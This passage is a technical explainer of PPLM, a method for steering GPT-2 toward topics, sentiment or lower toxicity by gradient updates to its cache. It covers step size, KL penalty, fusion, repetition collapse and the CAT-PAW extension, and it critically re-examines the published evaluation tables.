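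In the three-word example, one update before each of three tokens would give "lab" probabilities of 0.286, 0.404 and 0.527, the same as three updates before a single token. If the program restored the cache after each token, "lab" would stay at 0.286. With the published sentiment settings of α = 0.03, γ = 1 and ten updates per token, a layer's cache can move by up to 0.3 per token, or by 15 over fifty tokens if every update points in the same direction. Real updates won't all do so, but a small α can still produce a large change over a passage.

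The unsteered distribution in step 1 doesn't accumulate changes, because the program recomputes it by running the frozen model on the text so far, including any words that steering produced.

Because updates accumulate, steering continues to affect the text after a user switches it off partway through a passage. The program has an option that sets α to zero after a given number of tokens. This stops new updates, but the earlier ones remain in the cache.

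For bags of words, Dathathri and colleagues update only a window of the most recent tokens, so each cache entry stops changing once it leaves the window. The program departs from this method because it reverses the mask for the window. With a window of five and a longer text, it selects the five oldest positions and keeps changing them for the rest of the passage. According to the README, the code for the paper's experiments is in a separate folder, so this error may not affect the published results. It would affect anyone who used run_pplm.py with a window as a baseline for a new method.

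### Looking one token ahead

Each update considers only the next token. A model of p(x|a) would have to look further, because the attribute belongs to the finished text. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability for a next token w is

p(w | text so far, a) ∝ p(w | text so far) · p(a | text so far, w)

The last factor is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, averaged over all the ways the model might continue after w. PPLM's classifier instead scores the unfinished text as if it were complete.

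Suppose the text so far is "The food was", and the plain model gives "not" a probability of 0.2 and "great" a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that 30% of the continuations after "not" are positive ("not only fresh but cheap"), compared with 90% of those after "great". The correct weights are 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so between these two words "not" should have a 40% chance. A classifier that reads only the fragment might give "The food was not" a 0.05 probability of being positive and "The food was great" a 0.95 probability. The weights would then be 0.01 and 0.095, so "not" would have less than a 10% chance. A steered model that looks one token ahead would therefore tend to avoid sentences that take time to become positive.

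Dathathri and colleagues call this approach "greedy". The program can look further ahead with a classifier if its horizon_length setting is raised above the default of 1. It then feeds in the averaged embedding, uses the model's next prediction to average the embeddings again, and feeds in the result. The second average depends on a prediction from an input that isn't a real word, so the averaging method's bias would probably grow with each extra token.

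A bag of words measures even less, because its score is only the probability that the next token is on the list. Conditioning exactly on that event would produce a listed word at every step, so in the three-word example "lab" would have a probability of 1 at every position. Topic steering is therefore useful only when it stops well short of making a listed word certain.

Dathathri and colleagues also tested a baseline that applied Bayes' rule directly to the next token. It multiplied each candidate's probability by the sentiment classifier's p(a|x) for the text with that candidate added, then sampled from the five most likely tokens. Annotators found the requested sentiment in 18.9% of its passages. In a separate comparison, they found it in 19.3% of unsteered passages and 39.6% of passages steered by PPLM's gradient alone.

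The baseline is weak because one more token barely changes an average over the whole text. If a positive word raised the classifier's probability from 0.50 to 0.52, the word's weight would rise by only 4%. PPLM moves the cache the same distance however small that difference is, and does so ten times per token. Much of its control over sentiment therefore probably comes from shifting token probabilities further than Bayes' rule would with the same classifier.

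### How close PPLM is to Langevin sampling

Uber's article describes PPLM as "approximately implementing" the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin sampler, a stronger claim than the paper's "inspired by", though the article also mentions "important differences". The sampler draws from a distribution by repeatedly taking a step up the gradient of the log-probability, adding random noise, and then either accepting the move or returning to the previous point. The acceptance rule compares the probabilities of the two points and of the moves between them.

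A bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 shows why each operation matters. The gradient of its log-probability at x is −x. With a step size of 0.1, the sampler multiplies x by 0.9 and adds noise with variance 0.2. If it accepts every move, its values settle into a bell curve with a variance of about 1.05, which is 5% too high. The accept-or-reject step removes that error. Without the noise, x shrinks by 10% at each step from any starting point until it is practically 0, so the procedure finds the most probable value instead of sampling from the distribution.

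The image method that PPLM adapts keeps the noise but drops the accept-or-reject step, so it has an error like the 5% in this example. PPLM's published rule has no noise or accept-or-reject step, and run_pplm.py doesn't add them. PPLM also changes the first operation by discarding the gradient's length when γ = 1. A Langevin step needs that length so that moves become small near a peak. Without it, x on the bell curve would move 0.1 toward zero each time until it was jumping back and forth across zero. A sampler of this kind also usually needs many steps before its values follow the target distribution, while PPLM takes 3 to 10 and then fixes a token.

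In image generation, leaving out the noise can reduce variety. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier noiseless method that often produced the same picture from different starting points. For cardoons, a kind of thistle, it produced close-ups of a single plant on a green background. The missing noise may not have been the only cause, because the method also lacked a good model of which hidden codes were realistic. However, Nguyen and colleagues got their own best images from a variant they call "noiseless".

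When PPLM steers toward a topic, drawing tokens at random seems to give enough variety. Passages steered by gradient alone had a Dist-1 of 0.36, compared with 0.37 for unsteered ones. But Uber's program draws tokens at random only when the user adds the option `--sample`. By default it takes the most likely token, so repeated runs with the same settings should give the same passage.

There is no reason to think that PPLM samples from p(x|a). Bayes' rule defines a single p(x|a) for a given language model and attribute model, but PPLM produces a different distribution for each choice of α, m and γ, and nothing in the method identifies the setting that comes closest to p(x|a). At α = 0, the distribution is that of the plain model. So the share of PPLM's passages with some other property, such as mentioning a particular city, isn't a reliable estimate of how common that property is among all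 texts with the attribute. This matters less if the goal is only a readable passage about science.

The missing p(x) term would be a more serious problem for that user. The update rule as written follows only the attribute model's gradient. Nguyen and colleagues treat image methods that do this as a special case of their sampler, with the weights for realism and noise both set to zero. Such methods produce "fooling" images, which a classifier confidently assigns to a class but people can't recognise. Dathathri and colleagues expect the same failure in text if nothing constrains the updates, so PPLM adds the KL penalty in step 5 and the mixing in step 9.

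## Keeping the text fluent: step size, KL penalty and repetition

If PPLM followed only the attribute model's gradient, it would produce high-scoring text that reads badly. With a bag of words, the score is highest when the next token is certain to come from the list, so a passage that only repeats "experiment" would get the highest possible score for science.

A classifier's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data. The linear layer multiplies the averaged hidden state by fixed weights, so its logit for "very positive" keeps rising as long as the average moves in the direction of those weights. Real film reviews extend only a limited distance in that direction. Beyond that distance, the layer still returns confident scores despite having had no labelled examples there, and following the gradient leads there because the scores are higher.

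To keep steered text fluent, PPLM relies on the unsteered next-token distribution p, which gives a low probability to words that don't fit the sentence. It uses p in a KL penalty, which changes the update and therefore the cache, and in geometric-mean fusion, which changes only the sampling of the next token.

### The KL penalty

With the penalty included, each update follows the gradient of

log p(a|x) − λ_KL · KL(p̃‖p)

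where p̃ is the steered distribution. Dathathri and colleagues set λ_KL to 0.01 and report that this works well across tasks. They don't give the order of the two distributions. The program run_pplm.py uses the order shown here, which makes it costly for p̃ to favour tokens that p makes unlikely.

Dathathri and colleagues describe the penalty as a way of raising log p(x), but it does slightly more than that. Written out, the divergence is

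KL(p̃‖p) = Σ p̃ log p̃ − Σ p̃ log p

The KL penalty between the steered distribution p̃ and the original distribution p is Σ p̃ log p̃ − Σ p̃ log p. Lowering the second term, −Σ p̃ log p, raises the average log p of the next token, while the first term keeps p̃ spread out. Without the first term, the penalty would push all the probability onto the single most likely token, and the text would lose the variety that sampling provides.

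The penalty can be small compared with the gain in score. In the three-word example, one update raised the probability of "lab" from 0.186 to 0.286 and the score by 0.43. The divergence after that update is about 0.04 nats (using natural logarithms). Multiplying this by 0.01 gives a penalty of about 0.0004, roughly a thousandth of that gain.

The penalty doesn't affect the direction of that first update. The divergence is zero when ΔH is zero and can't be negative, so its gradient there is also zero. For small steps, the divergence grows with the square of the step. Halving the step in the example cuts the gain by about half, to 0.22, but cuts the divergence to a quarter, about 0.01.

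The penalty also does little to prevent a complete collapse. Making "lab" certain would raise the score by 1.68, from log 0.186 to log 1, and the divergence would also be 1.68. The gain and the divergence are equal for any bag of words if the listed words keep their relative proportions. A penalty weight of 0.01 therefore offsets one hundredth of the gain, and offsetting all of it would require a weight of 1.

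The balance is different for a classifier because its score may barely change from one token to the next. If a positive word raises the classifier's probability from 0.50 to 0.52, the log-probability rises by 0.039. If the unsteered model gives a word a probability of 0.02, the KL penalty for making that word certain is 3.9 nats, or 0.039 after weighting by λ_KL. So the same λ_KL could stop a sentiment classifier from forcing in a rare word while barely restraining a word list.

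### Geometric-mean fusion

After the last update, PPLM mixes the steered and unsteered distributions and draws the next token w from

(1/β) · p̃(w)^γ_gm · p(w)^(1−γ_gm)

where β makes the probabilities sum to 1. At γ_gm = 1 the result is the steered distribution, and at γ_gm = 0 it is the unsteered one. Dathathri and colleagues found that values from 0.8 to 0.95 work well.

The formula amounts to a weighted average of the logits. With γ_gm = 0.9, mixing changes the probability of "lab" from 0.286 to 0.275, "cake" from 0.383 to 0.395, and "the" from 0.331 to 0.330. Because the logits in this example are linear in v, a step of 0.45 instead of 0.5, without mixing, would have produced exactly the same probabilities.

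A geometric mean penalizes words that p makes very unlikely more than an ordinary average does. Suppose steering has raised an ill-fitting word from one in a million to 0.5, while a sensible word has a probability of 0.1 in both distributions. Steering alone makes the ill-fitting word five times as likely as the sensible one. An ordinary average with a weight of 0.9 on the steered distribution would leave it 4.5 times as likely, but the geometric mean with the same weight reduces this to about 1.3. Lowering γ_gm to 0.8 makes the sensible word almost three times as likely as the other, so even a small change in γ_gm can reverse which word is more likely.

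Fusion leaves every change to the cache in place. The next token starts from the fully edited cache, and fusion affects it only through the token that PPLM has just sampled.

In the three-word example, fusion removes a tenth of the change in the logits however small that change is, while the penalty has almost no effect on small steps. This may not hold for GPT-2, because the example has no very unlikely words and covers only one token, so the cache contains no earlier edits. After the first token of a real passage, p̃ already differs from p before the new updates begin, so the penalty has a difference to reduce from the start.

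Experiments don't settle the question either. Dathathri and colleagues' ablation study varied steering and reranking but not the two safeguards, the KL penalty and fusion. Madotto and colleagues found that PPLM's chat replies had lower perplexity than those of weighted decoding. They suggest that the two safeguards explain the difference, but they didn't test PPLM without them.

Neither safeguard is likely to help once a passage has begun to repeat itself, because the unsteered distribution p also depends on the repeated words, and language models tend to continue a repetition. After "experiment experiment experiment", the unsteered model probably also gives a high probability to another "experiment". The steered and unsteered distributions are then similar, so the KL divergence between them is small and mixing them changes little.

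### What happens as the step size grows

Dathathri and colleagues show the effect of α with science passages that all begin with "The potato", keeping the other settings the same.

| α | How the passage continues |
|---|---|
| 0 | Potato chips as one of the world's best-selling snacks |
| 0.0001 | A tuber "of the carrot family", with a list of its vitamins and minerals |
| 0.001 | The same opening, then uses in food additives and pharmaceuticals |
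| 0.005 | An ancient crop that supplies energy and fibre |
| 0.01 | Researchers at Johns Hopkins University find that potatoes can be toxic |
| 0.02 | A study in *Nature Communications* traces the taste to one gene |
| 0.03 | A German research team asks how potatoes might change the body's chemistry |
| 0.04 | Potatoes have a structure "called an electron spin resonance" |
| 0.05 | "Scientists experiment and experiment experiment", repeated to the end |
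| 0.1 | "experiment" from the eighth word onward |

The text stays grammatical up to 0.04, although the content gets stranger. Electron spin resonance is a measuring technique, not a structure in potatoes.

The stronger settings don't just add more words from the list. At 0.01, the only exact match with the science list is "fact", in the phrase "In fact". At 0.04, the only one is "chemical", which appears twice. At 0.05, the model repeats a single listed word, which the bag-of-words score rewards.

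The series has only one passage per setting, so it doesn't establish 0.04 as a safe limit. Dathathri and colleagues show two other science passages about potatoes that collapsed at 0.03, one into repeating "experiment" and the other into repeating "science". It is safer to assume that raising α increases the risk of collapse than that collapse begins at a fixed value.

That leaves little room for openings far from the topic, which needed an α of 0.02 or 0.03. Those two passages collapsed at 0.03.

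### The published settings

The table gives the settings for the paper's main experiments. Here r is the number of samples per batch for reranking, and τ is the lowest acceptable average of a passage's Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 scores.

| Attribute | α | m | γ | λ_KL | γ_gm | r | τ | Part of the cache updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, legal, computers, space, science, military | 0.01 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.85 | Last 5 tokens |
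| Religion | 0.01 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.85 | Last 5 tokens |
| Positive and negative sentiment | 0.03 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.9 | All tokens |
| Less toxicity | 0.02 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | All tokens |

For topics, Dathathri and colleagues kept the three highest-scoring passages from one batch of ten. For sentiment, they kept the best passage from each of three batches. For the toxicity runs, they set r to 1 and τ to 0, which turned off both reranking and the repetition filter.

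Religion is the only topic with γ_gm at 0.8, and the paper gives no reason. The topic's word list may be the cause. It includes "choice", "control", "community" and "connection", which fit into almost any text, so the steering may have needed to be offset by more weight on the unmodified model's distribution.

A larger α in the table doesn't necessarily mean stronger steering, because the length of the update also depends on γ. The α for sentiment is three times the α for topics, but the two also use different values of γ.

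### Preventing repetition

The most direct way to reduce repetition is to lower the step size α, which shortens every update in every layer but also weakens the attribute. The other remedies are meant to keep the attribute strong while limiting the damage to fluency.

One way to keep the text fluent is to stop updating the cache partway through the passage. Because changes accumulate, a step that is harmless at the tenth token may be too large at the fortieth. Dathathri and colleagues demonstrate this with a passage that collapsed at a step size of 0.03. With updates at every token, it reads "A potato chip experiment, or experiment experiment" and never recovers. When they stopped the updates after 20 tokens, the passage began with the same words but went on to define a "chip experiment" as a way of measuring how food turns into a drug. The definition isn't sensible, but it is written in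 sentences, and it is still about science because the earlier changes remain in the cache. The updates presumably have to stop before the repetition starts, since a model tends to extend a run of identical words.

The five-token window also limits accumulation, by capping the number of updates each cache entry receives. With three updates per token, an entry receives at most 15, whereas one updated throughout a 50-token passage would receive 150. The window also saves computation. Dathathri and colleagues report that it made topic passages more fluent, but they didn't use it with classifiers.

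Dathathri and colleagues intended the special normalisation for bags of words as another guard against repetition. It divides by the largest gradient so far, which keeps the step short when the current gradient is weak.

The last remedy filters finished passages. Dathathri and colleagues averaged the three Dist scores of each sample and discarded it if the average was below τ. For example, suppose the first 20 tokens of a 50-token passage are all different and the other 30 are all "experiment". The passage has 21 different words, 21 different pairs and 21 different triples, so each Dist score is 0.42. The average is far below a threshold of 0.85, so the filter removes the passage.

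The filter is much less effective against a word that recurs with other words in between. For example, the restaurant passage with "two additional space spaces" has a Dist-1 of 0.67, a Dist-2 of 0.94 and a Dist-3 of 0.96, counting by words and ignoring punctuation and capitals. The average is about 0.86, just high enough to pass. "Space" has a different neighbour nearly every time, so almost all the pairs and triples are new, which raises the average despite the repeated word. A separate limit on Dist-1, or a count of how often the most frequent listed word appears, could catch such passages.

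In the README for the code, Dathathri and colleagues give advice on adjusting the program. The table adds the likely drawback of each change.

| Symptom | Change | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic or sentiment is too weak | Raise `--stepsize` | Each update moves the cache further | Repetition becomes more likely |
| The topic or sentiment is too strong | Lower `--stepsize` | The text moves toward plain GPT-2, which returns at 0 | The attribute may disappear |
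| Words repeat, as in "science science experiment experiment" | Lower `--stepsize` | The repeated word gains less probability | The attribute weakens |
| Words repeat | Raise `--kl_scale` (λ_KL) | Updates stay closer to the unsteered distribution | A small increase from 0.01 may have no visible effect on a word list |
| Words repeat | Lower `--gm_scale` (γ_gm) | The unsteered model has more influence on each draw | The changes in the cache remain |
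| Words repeat | Set `--grad-length`, for example to 30 | Updates stop after that many tokens | The topic may fade in a long passage |

The README's sample command for a military passage about "The potato" sets γ_gm to 0.99, which almost turns fusion off. If the command produces repetitive text, users could first try the paper's value of 0.9.

### Step size and number of updates in dialogue

Madotto and colleagues tested a grid of values for α and the number of updates while steering the chat model DialoGPT toward positive and negative replies. For each setting, they added the log of the reply's perplexity to the loss of a separate sentiment classifier, after normalising. A low total means the reply is fluent and has the right sentiment.

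With small steps and few updates, the replies stayed positive even when the target was negative. DialoGPT tends to be positive without steering, which Madotto and colleagues attribute to its developers removing toxic replies from the training data. Once both the step size α and the number of updates passed a certain point, the replies lost fluency. Between these extremes, a narrower range of settings gave fluent negative replies than fluent positive ones.

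This fits the update rule. With γ = 1, m updates of size α can move a layer's cache by at most α · m for each token, so ten updates of 0.03 and three of 0.1 have the same limit of 0.3. The ten short steps can still follow a curve that three long ones would overshoot, because PPLM recalculates the gradient after each update. But raising either the step size or the number of updates uses up more of the distance the cache can move before the text becomes less fluent, and that distance is shorter when the model tends away from the target. A setting that works for positive text therefore may not work for negative text on the same model.

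A fluent reply with the wrong sentiment can have the same total on the combined measure as a broken reply with the right sentiment. The plots show which settings work, but a user would still have to read some replies to find out what has gone wrong at a poor setting.

### Steering only where the words fit

All the settings so far apply the same strength at every position. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, attribute the loss of fluency to this. Their method, CAT-PAW, adjusts the strength before each token according to how well the attribute fits there. They tested it on PPLM and three other steering methods, all with GPT-2 medium.

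Their main example is a passage that begins with "The potato" and is steered toward the military topic. They measure PPLM's strength as the number of updates times the step size, so the published setting for topics is 0.03. At that strength, the passage was about vegetables in Europe and had no military content. At 0.06, it described the Chinese government launching an "anti-pest attack" on the potato plant. At 0.09, it described the potato as "one of the world's first war weapons" and ended in "war war for war".

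The problem began after the words "one of the world's first", where PPLM made "war" the most likely next token. The unsteered model's most likely next tokens included "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits", and none of its top ten was related to the military.

CAT-PAW adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to a list of keywords. Call the total t. It then multiplies the steering strength by

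f = t / τ_H

where τ_H is a threshold that the user sets. For military text it was 0.01. If military words have a total probability of 0.001, the strength falls to a tenth, and if they have 0.03, it triples. In the potato passage, CAT-PAW let the model write "first major crops". Later the text reached "the British", where "army" and "navy" were already among the unsteered model's top candidates, and it continued with the navy's food supply in the Napoleonic period.

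Because the bag-of-words score is a logarithm, plain gradient ascent pushes hardest where the listed words are least likely. CAT-PAW's factor of t/τ_H counteracts this. The gradient of log t is the gradient of t divided by t, so multiplying by t/τ_H cancels the division by t and leaves the gradient of t divided by τ_H. This is small when the listed words don't fit. In PPLM the cancellation is only approximate, because the t in the factor comes from the unsteered distribution and the normalisation changes the gradient lengths again. Still, CAT-PAW does explicitly what Dathathri and colleagues hoped to achieve by dividing by the largest gradient.

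To measure the trade-off, Gu and colleagues ran each method at many control strengths and fitted a line to perplexity against control. The slope is the perplexity added per unit of control, so lower is better. For sentiment, a unit is a rise from 0 to 100% in a classifier's probability that the text is positive, and for topics it is one more keyword per passage. The table compares PPLM alone with PPLM plus the keyword version of CAT-PAW, averaged over all strengths. "Ordinary" openings come from the main PPLM experiments, and "hard" openings include "My dog died" for positive text and "The potato" for military text.

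| Task | Slope | Average perplexity | Average control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, hard openings | 136.7 → 56.8 | 40.7 → 28.3 | 47.6% → 47.2% positive |
| Positive, ordinary openings | 127.1 → 56.8 | 56.4 → 48.5 | 65.5% → 66.6% positive |
| Military, hard openings | 9.4 → 5.6 | 68.1 → 64.7 | 1.37 → 2.03 keywords |
| Military, ordinary openings | 1.3 → 0.5 | 45.1 → 44.5 | 1.10 → 1.23 keywords |

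CAT-PAW lowers perplexity in every row while control stays about the same or rises, so the gain in fluency doesn't come only from weaker steering. For military text, the benefit depends heavily on the opening. With ordinary openings, PPLM lost little fluency on its own, and CAT-PAW lowered the average perplexity by less than a point. Gu and colleagues report a slope of 56.84 for both sets of positive passages with CAT-PAW, and one of the two may be a copying error.

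They also used CAT-PAW to reduce toxicity, testing it on two openings that tend to provoke toxic text. The method steers strongly when toxic words are likely and very little otherwise. Average toxicity was 43.9%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary PPLM, and average perplexity was 21.9, compared with 30.6 for PPLM and 19.6 for the unsteered model. The method is well suited to avoiding unwanted content because most positions in a text need no correction.

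The method's weak point is its keyword list. Gu and colleagues found military text harder than other topics because many military words, such as "win", "tank" and "company", have everyday meanings. A high total for such words doesn't show that the sentence can turn naturally to a military topic. The method also needs a list for sentiment, even when a classifier supplies the gradient. Gu and colleagues drew their sentiment list largely from review data, and its positive words include "espresso", "bedrooms" and "processor". They acknowledge that the method can't handle a style such as clickbait, which has no characteristic vocabulary.

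They also trained a small network to predict from the text so far whether the next token should express the attribute. The network had to learn from automatically generated labels, and on PPLM it reduced perplexity less than the keyword version did. For positive text with hard openings, average perplexity was 33.1 with the network and 28.3 with the keyword version.

A later test in *LiFi* (Shi, Cai and Yang, 2024) was less favourable. It added the keyword version of CAT-PAW to DExperts, which steers with two fine-tuned language models, one trained on text with the attribute and one on text with its opposite. On neutral openings steered toward positive sentiment, the average probability of positive sentiment rose from 90.9% to 91.7%, but perplexity rose from 53.6 to 81.6. Gu and colleagues had found that adding CAT-PAW to DExperts slightly lowered perplexity.

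The two tests used different steering strengths. Gu and colleagues averaged over a range of strengths, with positivity a little above 50%, while Shi and colleagues chose the settings that gave the strongest control while keeping the text adequately fluent. At such a setting, multiplying the strength further at favourable positions could easily overshoot. Gu and colleagues noticed this risk and capped the multiplied strength in most of their experiments, but not in their early ones on PPLM. Someone adding CAT-PAW to PPLM would do well to include the cap and check perplexity at the intended strength.

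## What the evaluations show, and how to read them

PPLM can strengthen an attribute in two ways. The gradient changes what the model writes, while *reranking* generates several passages and keeps those that the attribute model scores highest. To separate the two effects, Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants:

- B is unsteered GPT-2 medium, sampled once.
- BR is unsteered GPT-2 medium with reranking.
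- BC uses the gradient and samples once.
- BCR uses the gradient and then reranks.

The PPLM topic evaluation used 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", and generated three passages from each opening for each of seven topics, for a total of 420 passages per variant. The sentiment evaluation used 15 openings, such as "The lake" and "The president of the country", and generated three very positive and three very negative passages from each, for a total of 90 per variant.

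Nine professional annotators judged passages in pairs, one from each of two variants, without knowing which variant had produced which. For each pair, three annotators decided whether the first passage, the second, both or neither had the requested attribute, and the majority verdict counted. They also rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topics) | Requested sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
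|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| BR | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| BC | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| BCR | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

### Topics

For topics, the gradient did most of the work. It added 35.8 points on its own, while reranking on its own added 4.7. (In their discussion, Dathathri and colleagues swap the figures for B and BR, but their tables agree on the order shown here.)

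The comparison is a little unfair to reranking, because the reranked topic variants kept three passages out of ten instead of the single best. If 11.1% of unsteered passages are on topic, a batch of ten contains 1.1 of them on average, so even perfect selection of three would get at most 37% on topic. BC reached 46.9% using the gradient without any selection, which is more than selecting three from ten unsteered passages could achieve.

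The results for individual topics contain an apparent error:

| Topic | B | BR | BC | BCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 4.4% | 5.0% | 18.9% | 27.2% |
| Religion | 5.2% | 7.4% | 56.9% | 54.2% |
| Politics | 20.0% | 35.6% | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Science | 24.4% | 28.9% | 49.4% | 61.7% |
| Legal | 6.7% | 11.2% | 28.9% | 40.6% |
| Space | 7.2% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 45.0% |
| Computers | 8.3% | 15.6% | 5.8% | 64.4% |

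The entries in the BC column average 33.8%, but the main results give 46.9%. The other three columns match their stated averages to within about 0.3 points. The likely cause is an error in the BC entries for space (4.7%) and computers (5.8%). If only 5.8% of steered computer passages were on topic, ten passages would include 0.58 on-topic ones on average, so keeping three of the ten could give at most 19% on topic. But BCR chose from such passages and reached 64.4%. The same argument rules out 4.7% for space. If both entries have a misplaced decimal point and should be about 47% and 58%, the column averages 47.3%, close to the stated 46.9%.

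Dathathri and colleagues say that computers and space are harder topics to control. That fits the two doubtful entries but not the BCR column, where computers come second and the military topic comes last. Even if the printed entries are correct, the gradient still roughly tripled the share of on-topic text, so the main conclusion holds either way.

### Sentiment

For sentiment, the gradient alone did no better than reranking alone, at 39.6% and 41.5%. These averages combine two very different results:

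| Target | B | BR | BC | BCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 3.7% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| Very negative | 34.8% | 54.8% | 37.8% | 72.6% |

GPT-2 rarely wrote a positive passage from these openings. Ten attempts would contain 0.37 positive passages on average, so choosing the best of ten could succeed at most 37% of the time. BR came fairly close to that limit. The gradient was more useful here because it made positive passages more common among the attempts.

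A batch of ten passages already contained about 3.5 negative ones, so there were plenty to choose from when reranking. The gradient alone added only three points, which could be due to chance with 45 passages. Reranking is therefore a sensible first step when the model already shows the desired property in a third of its output.

Reranking depends on how accurately the classifier chooses among the candidates. An average batch contained 3.5 negative passages, so a perfect classifier would have found one nearly every time unless those passages were concentrated in a few openings. BR succeeded only 54.8% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the repetition filter, which discards some candidates, but the classifier probably also disagreed with the annotators about which passages were most negative.

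The gradient also made sentiment passages less fluent. It lowered the average rating from 3.54 to 2.79, a drop too large to be chance with 90 passages per variant. Reranking raised the rating to 3.29, presumably because the filter removed repetitive passages and there were ten candidates to choose from. Dathathri and colleagues describe this rating as similar to those of the unsteered variants, but it is 0.36 below that of BR, which had the same number of candidates.

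Perplexity did not reflect this loss. It averaged 42.1 for B and 41.8 for BC, so by that measure the steered text was slightly more fluent.

### The comparison with CTRL

Dathathri and colleagues conclude that PPLM performs about as well as CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues trained with control codes. In direct comparisons, annotators found the requested sentiment in 70.0% of passages from PPLM's BCR variant and 76.7% of passages from CTRL. An outside classifier trained on IMDB film reviews detected it in 78.8% of BCR passages and 96.6% of CTRL passages.

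The human comparison is too small to establish parity. CTRL produced one passage per opening and sentiment, or 30 in total, so the two percentages correspond to 21 and 23 passages. A real difference of ten or fifteen points in either direction could easily produce that result.

The 18-point gap in classifier scores is harder to dismiss, and the raw scores understate it. The classifier has only two labels, so it must label neutral text either positive or negative, and it assigned the target sentiment to 52.2% of unsteered passages. From that baseline, BCR covered 56% of the distance to a perfect score and CTRL covered 93%. However, the classifier may have been biased towards CTRL, which used its control code for Amazon reviews. A classifier trained on reviews is likely to be most confident about text that reads like one.

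BCR also had ten attempts at each sentiment passage and chose one, while CTRL had a single attempt. BC, which like CTRL had one attempt, scored 39.6% with the annotators and 64.4% with the outside classifier. Dathathri and colleagues didn't compare BC with CTRL directly, but both figures are far below CTRL's. The claim that PPLM matches CTRL on sentiment therefore depends on reranking.

Annotators judged 56.0% of BCR passages and 50.0% of CTRL passages to be on topic. CTRL's results varied widely across the five topics that had a matching code. All its religion passages were on topic, compared with 50% for politics, 40% for science, 35% for computers and 25% for legal text. Without religion, its average falls to 37.5%. Part of this variation may reflect how closely CTRL's existing codes matched the topics, which is a problem that PPLM's word lists avoid. For example, religion used the code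 "Christianity" and computers used "Technologies".

The other two baselines are less informative. Weighted decoding averaged 35.7% of passages on topic, against 47.8% for BCR, but on legal text it reached 63.3%, while BCR reached 40.6% in the comparison of the four variants. The GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had tuned for positive text scored only 13.3% with the annotators, against 84.4% for BCR. The tuned model's score is 26.7% in a more detailed table, exactly twice as high, perhaps because the 13.3% also averages in a zero for negative text, which the model wasn't built to write. The outside classifier labeled 77.8% of its passages positive. The annotators' score may be lower because they compared passages and credited only a glowing one over a mildly positive one, whereas a two-label classifier would count both.

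Scores from paired judgments also shift between comparisons. BCR's sentiment score was 73.7% against the other variants and 61.1% against weighted decoding, although both comparisons used the same openings and the same two targets. A ten-point difference between percentages from separate comparisons is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Toxicity

The strongest result in the PPLM paper concerns *adversarial triggers*, strings of words that earlier researchers had optimized to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Dathathri and colleagues generated 50 passages from each of ten triggers, and four volunteers labelled each passage as toxic or not. Using PPLM to steer away from toxicity reduced the number of toxic passages from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 (4.6%). Toxicity fell sharply for every trigger, to at most 6 passages out of 50. The experiment used no reranking, so the reduction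 came from the gradient steering.

They also tried three ordinary openings, each a single word for an ethnic or religious group:

| Opening | Toxic without PPLM | Toxic with PPLM | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.36 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if PPLM had no effect. None of the three is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the third, 0.36, appears to be wrong. According to the table, the test is for a fall in toxicity, but toxicity rose for this opening. A standard test for a fall gives about 0.64, while a test for a rise gives 0.36.

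Over all three openings, the count fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, which is consistent with either a useful reduction or none. Dathathri and colleagues write that the method works well on both kinds of prompt, but their data support this only for the triggers. They give no fluency scores for the detoxified passages, so readers can't tell from the counts how many were readable as well as harmless.

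### Results from other researchers

Other groups soon used PPLM as a baseline for their own methods. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used the openings of book chapters as prompts and steered the tone of the continuations. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) repeated the topic experiment and added a test on poetry. *DExperts* (2021) tested toxicity and sentiment on a larger set of prompts. All three used versions of GPT-2, so their results apply to models of that generation. The table compares a model steered with PPLM to the same model without steering.

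| Test | Base model | Measure of control | Unsteered → PPLM | Fluency, unsteered → PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven topics (Yang and Klein) | GPT-2 medium | Related words per passage | 0.22 → 0.48 | Perplexity 37.1 → 43.1 |
| Positive book text (Krause and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL | Positivity, 1 to 5 | 3.18 → 3.53 | Resemblance to a book, 1 to 5: 4.18 → 4.14 |
| Negative book text (Krause and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL | Positivity, 1 to 5 | 3.18 → 2.62 | Resemblance to a book, 1 to 5: 4.18 → 3.96 |
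| Less toxicity (*DExperts*) | GPT-2 Large | Chance of a toxic text in 25 attempts | 52.0% → 51.8% | Perplexity 25.5 → 32.6 |
| Positive, neutral prompts (*DExperts*) | GPT-2 Large | Share positive | 50.0% → 52.7% | Perplexity 29.3 → 142.1 |
| Negative, neutral prompts (*DExperts*) | GPT-2 Large | Share positive | 50.0% → 39.1% | Perplexity 29.3 → 181.8 |

Yang and Klein's topic test nearly replicates the original. They used the same seven topics, 20 openings and 420 passages, and left out reranking, so their PPLM corresponds to BC. In paired comparisons with their own method, judges found 45% of PPLM passages on topic, compared with 46.9% in the original test.

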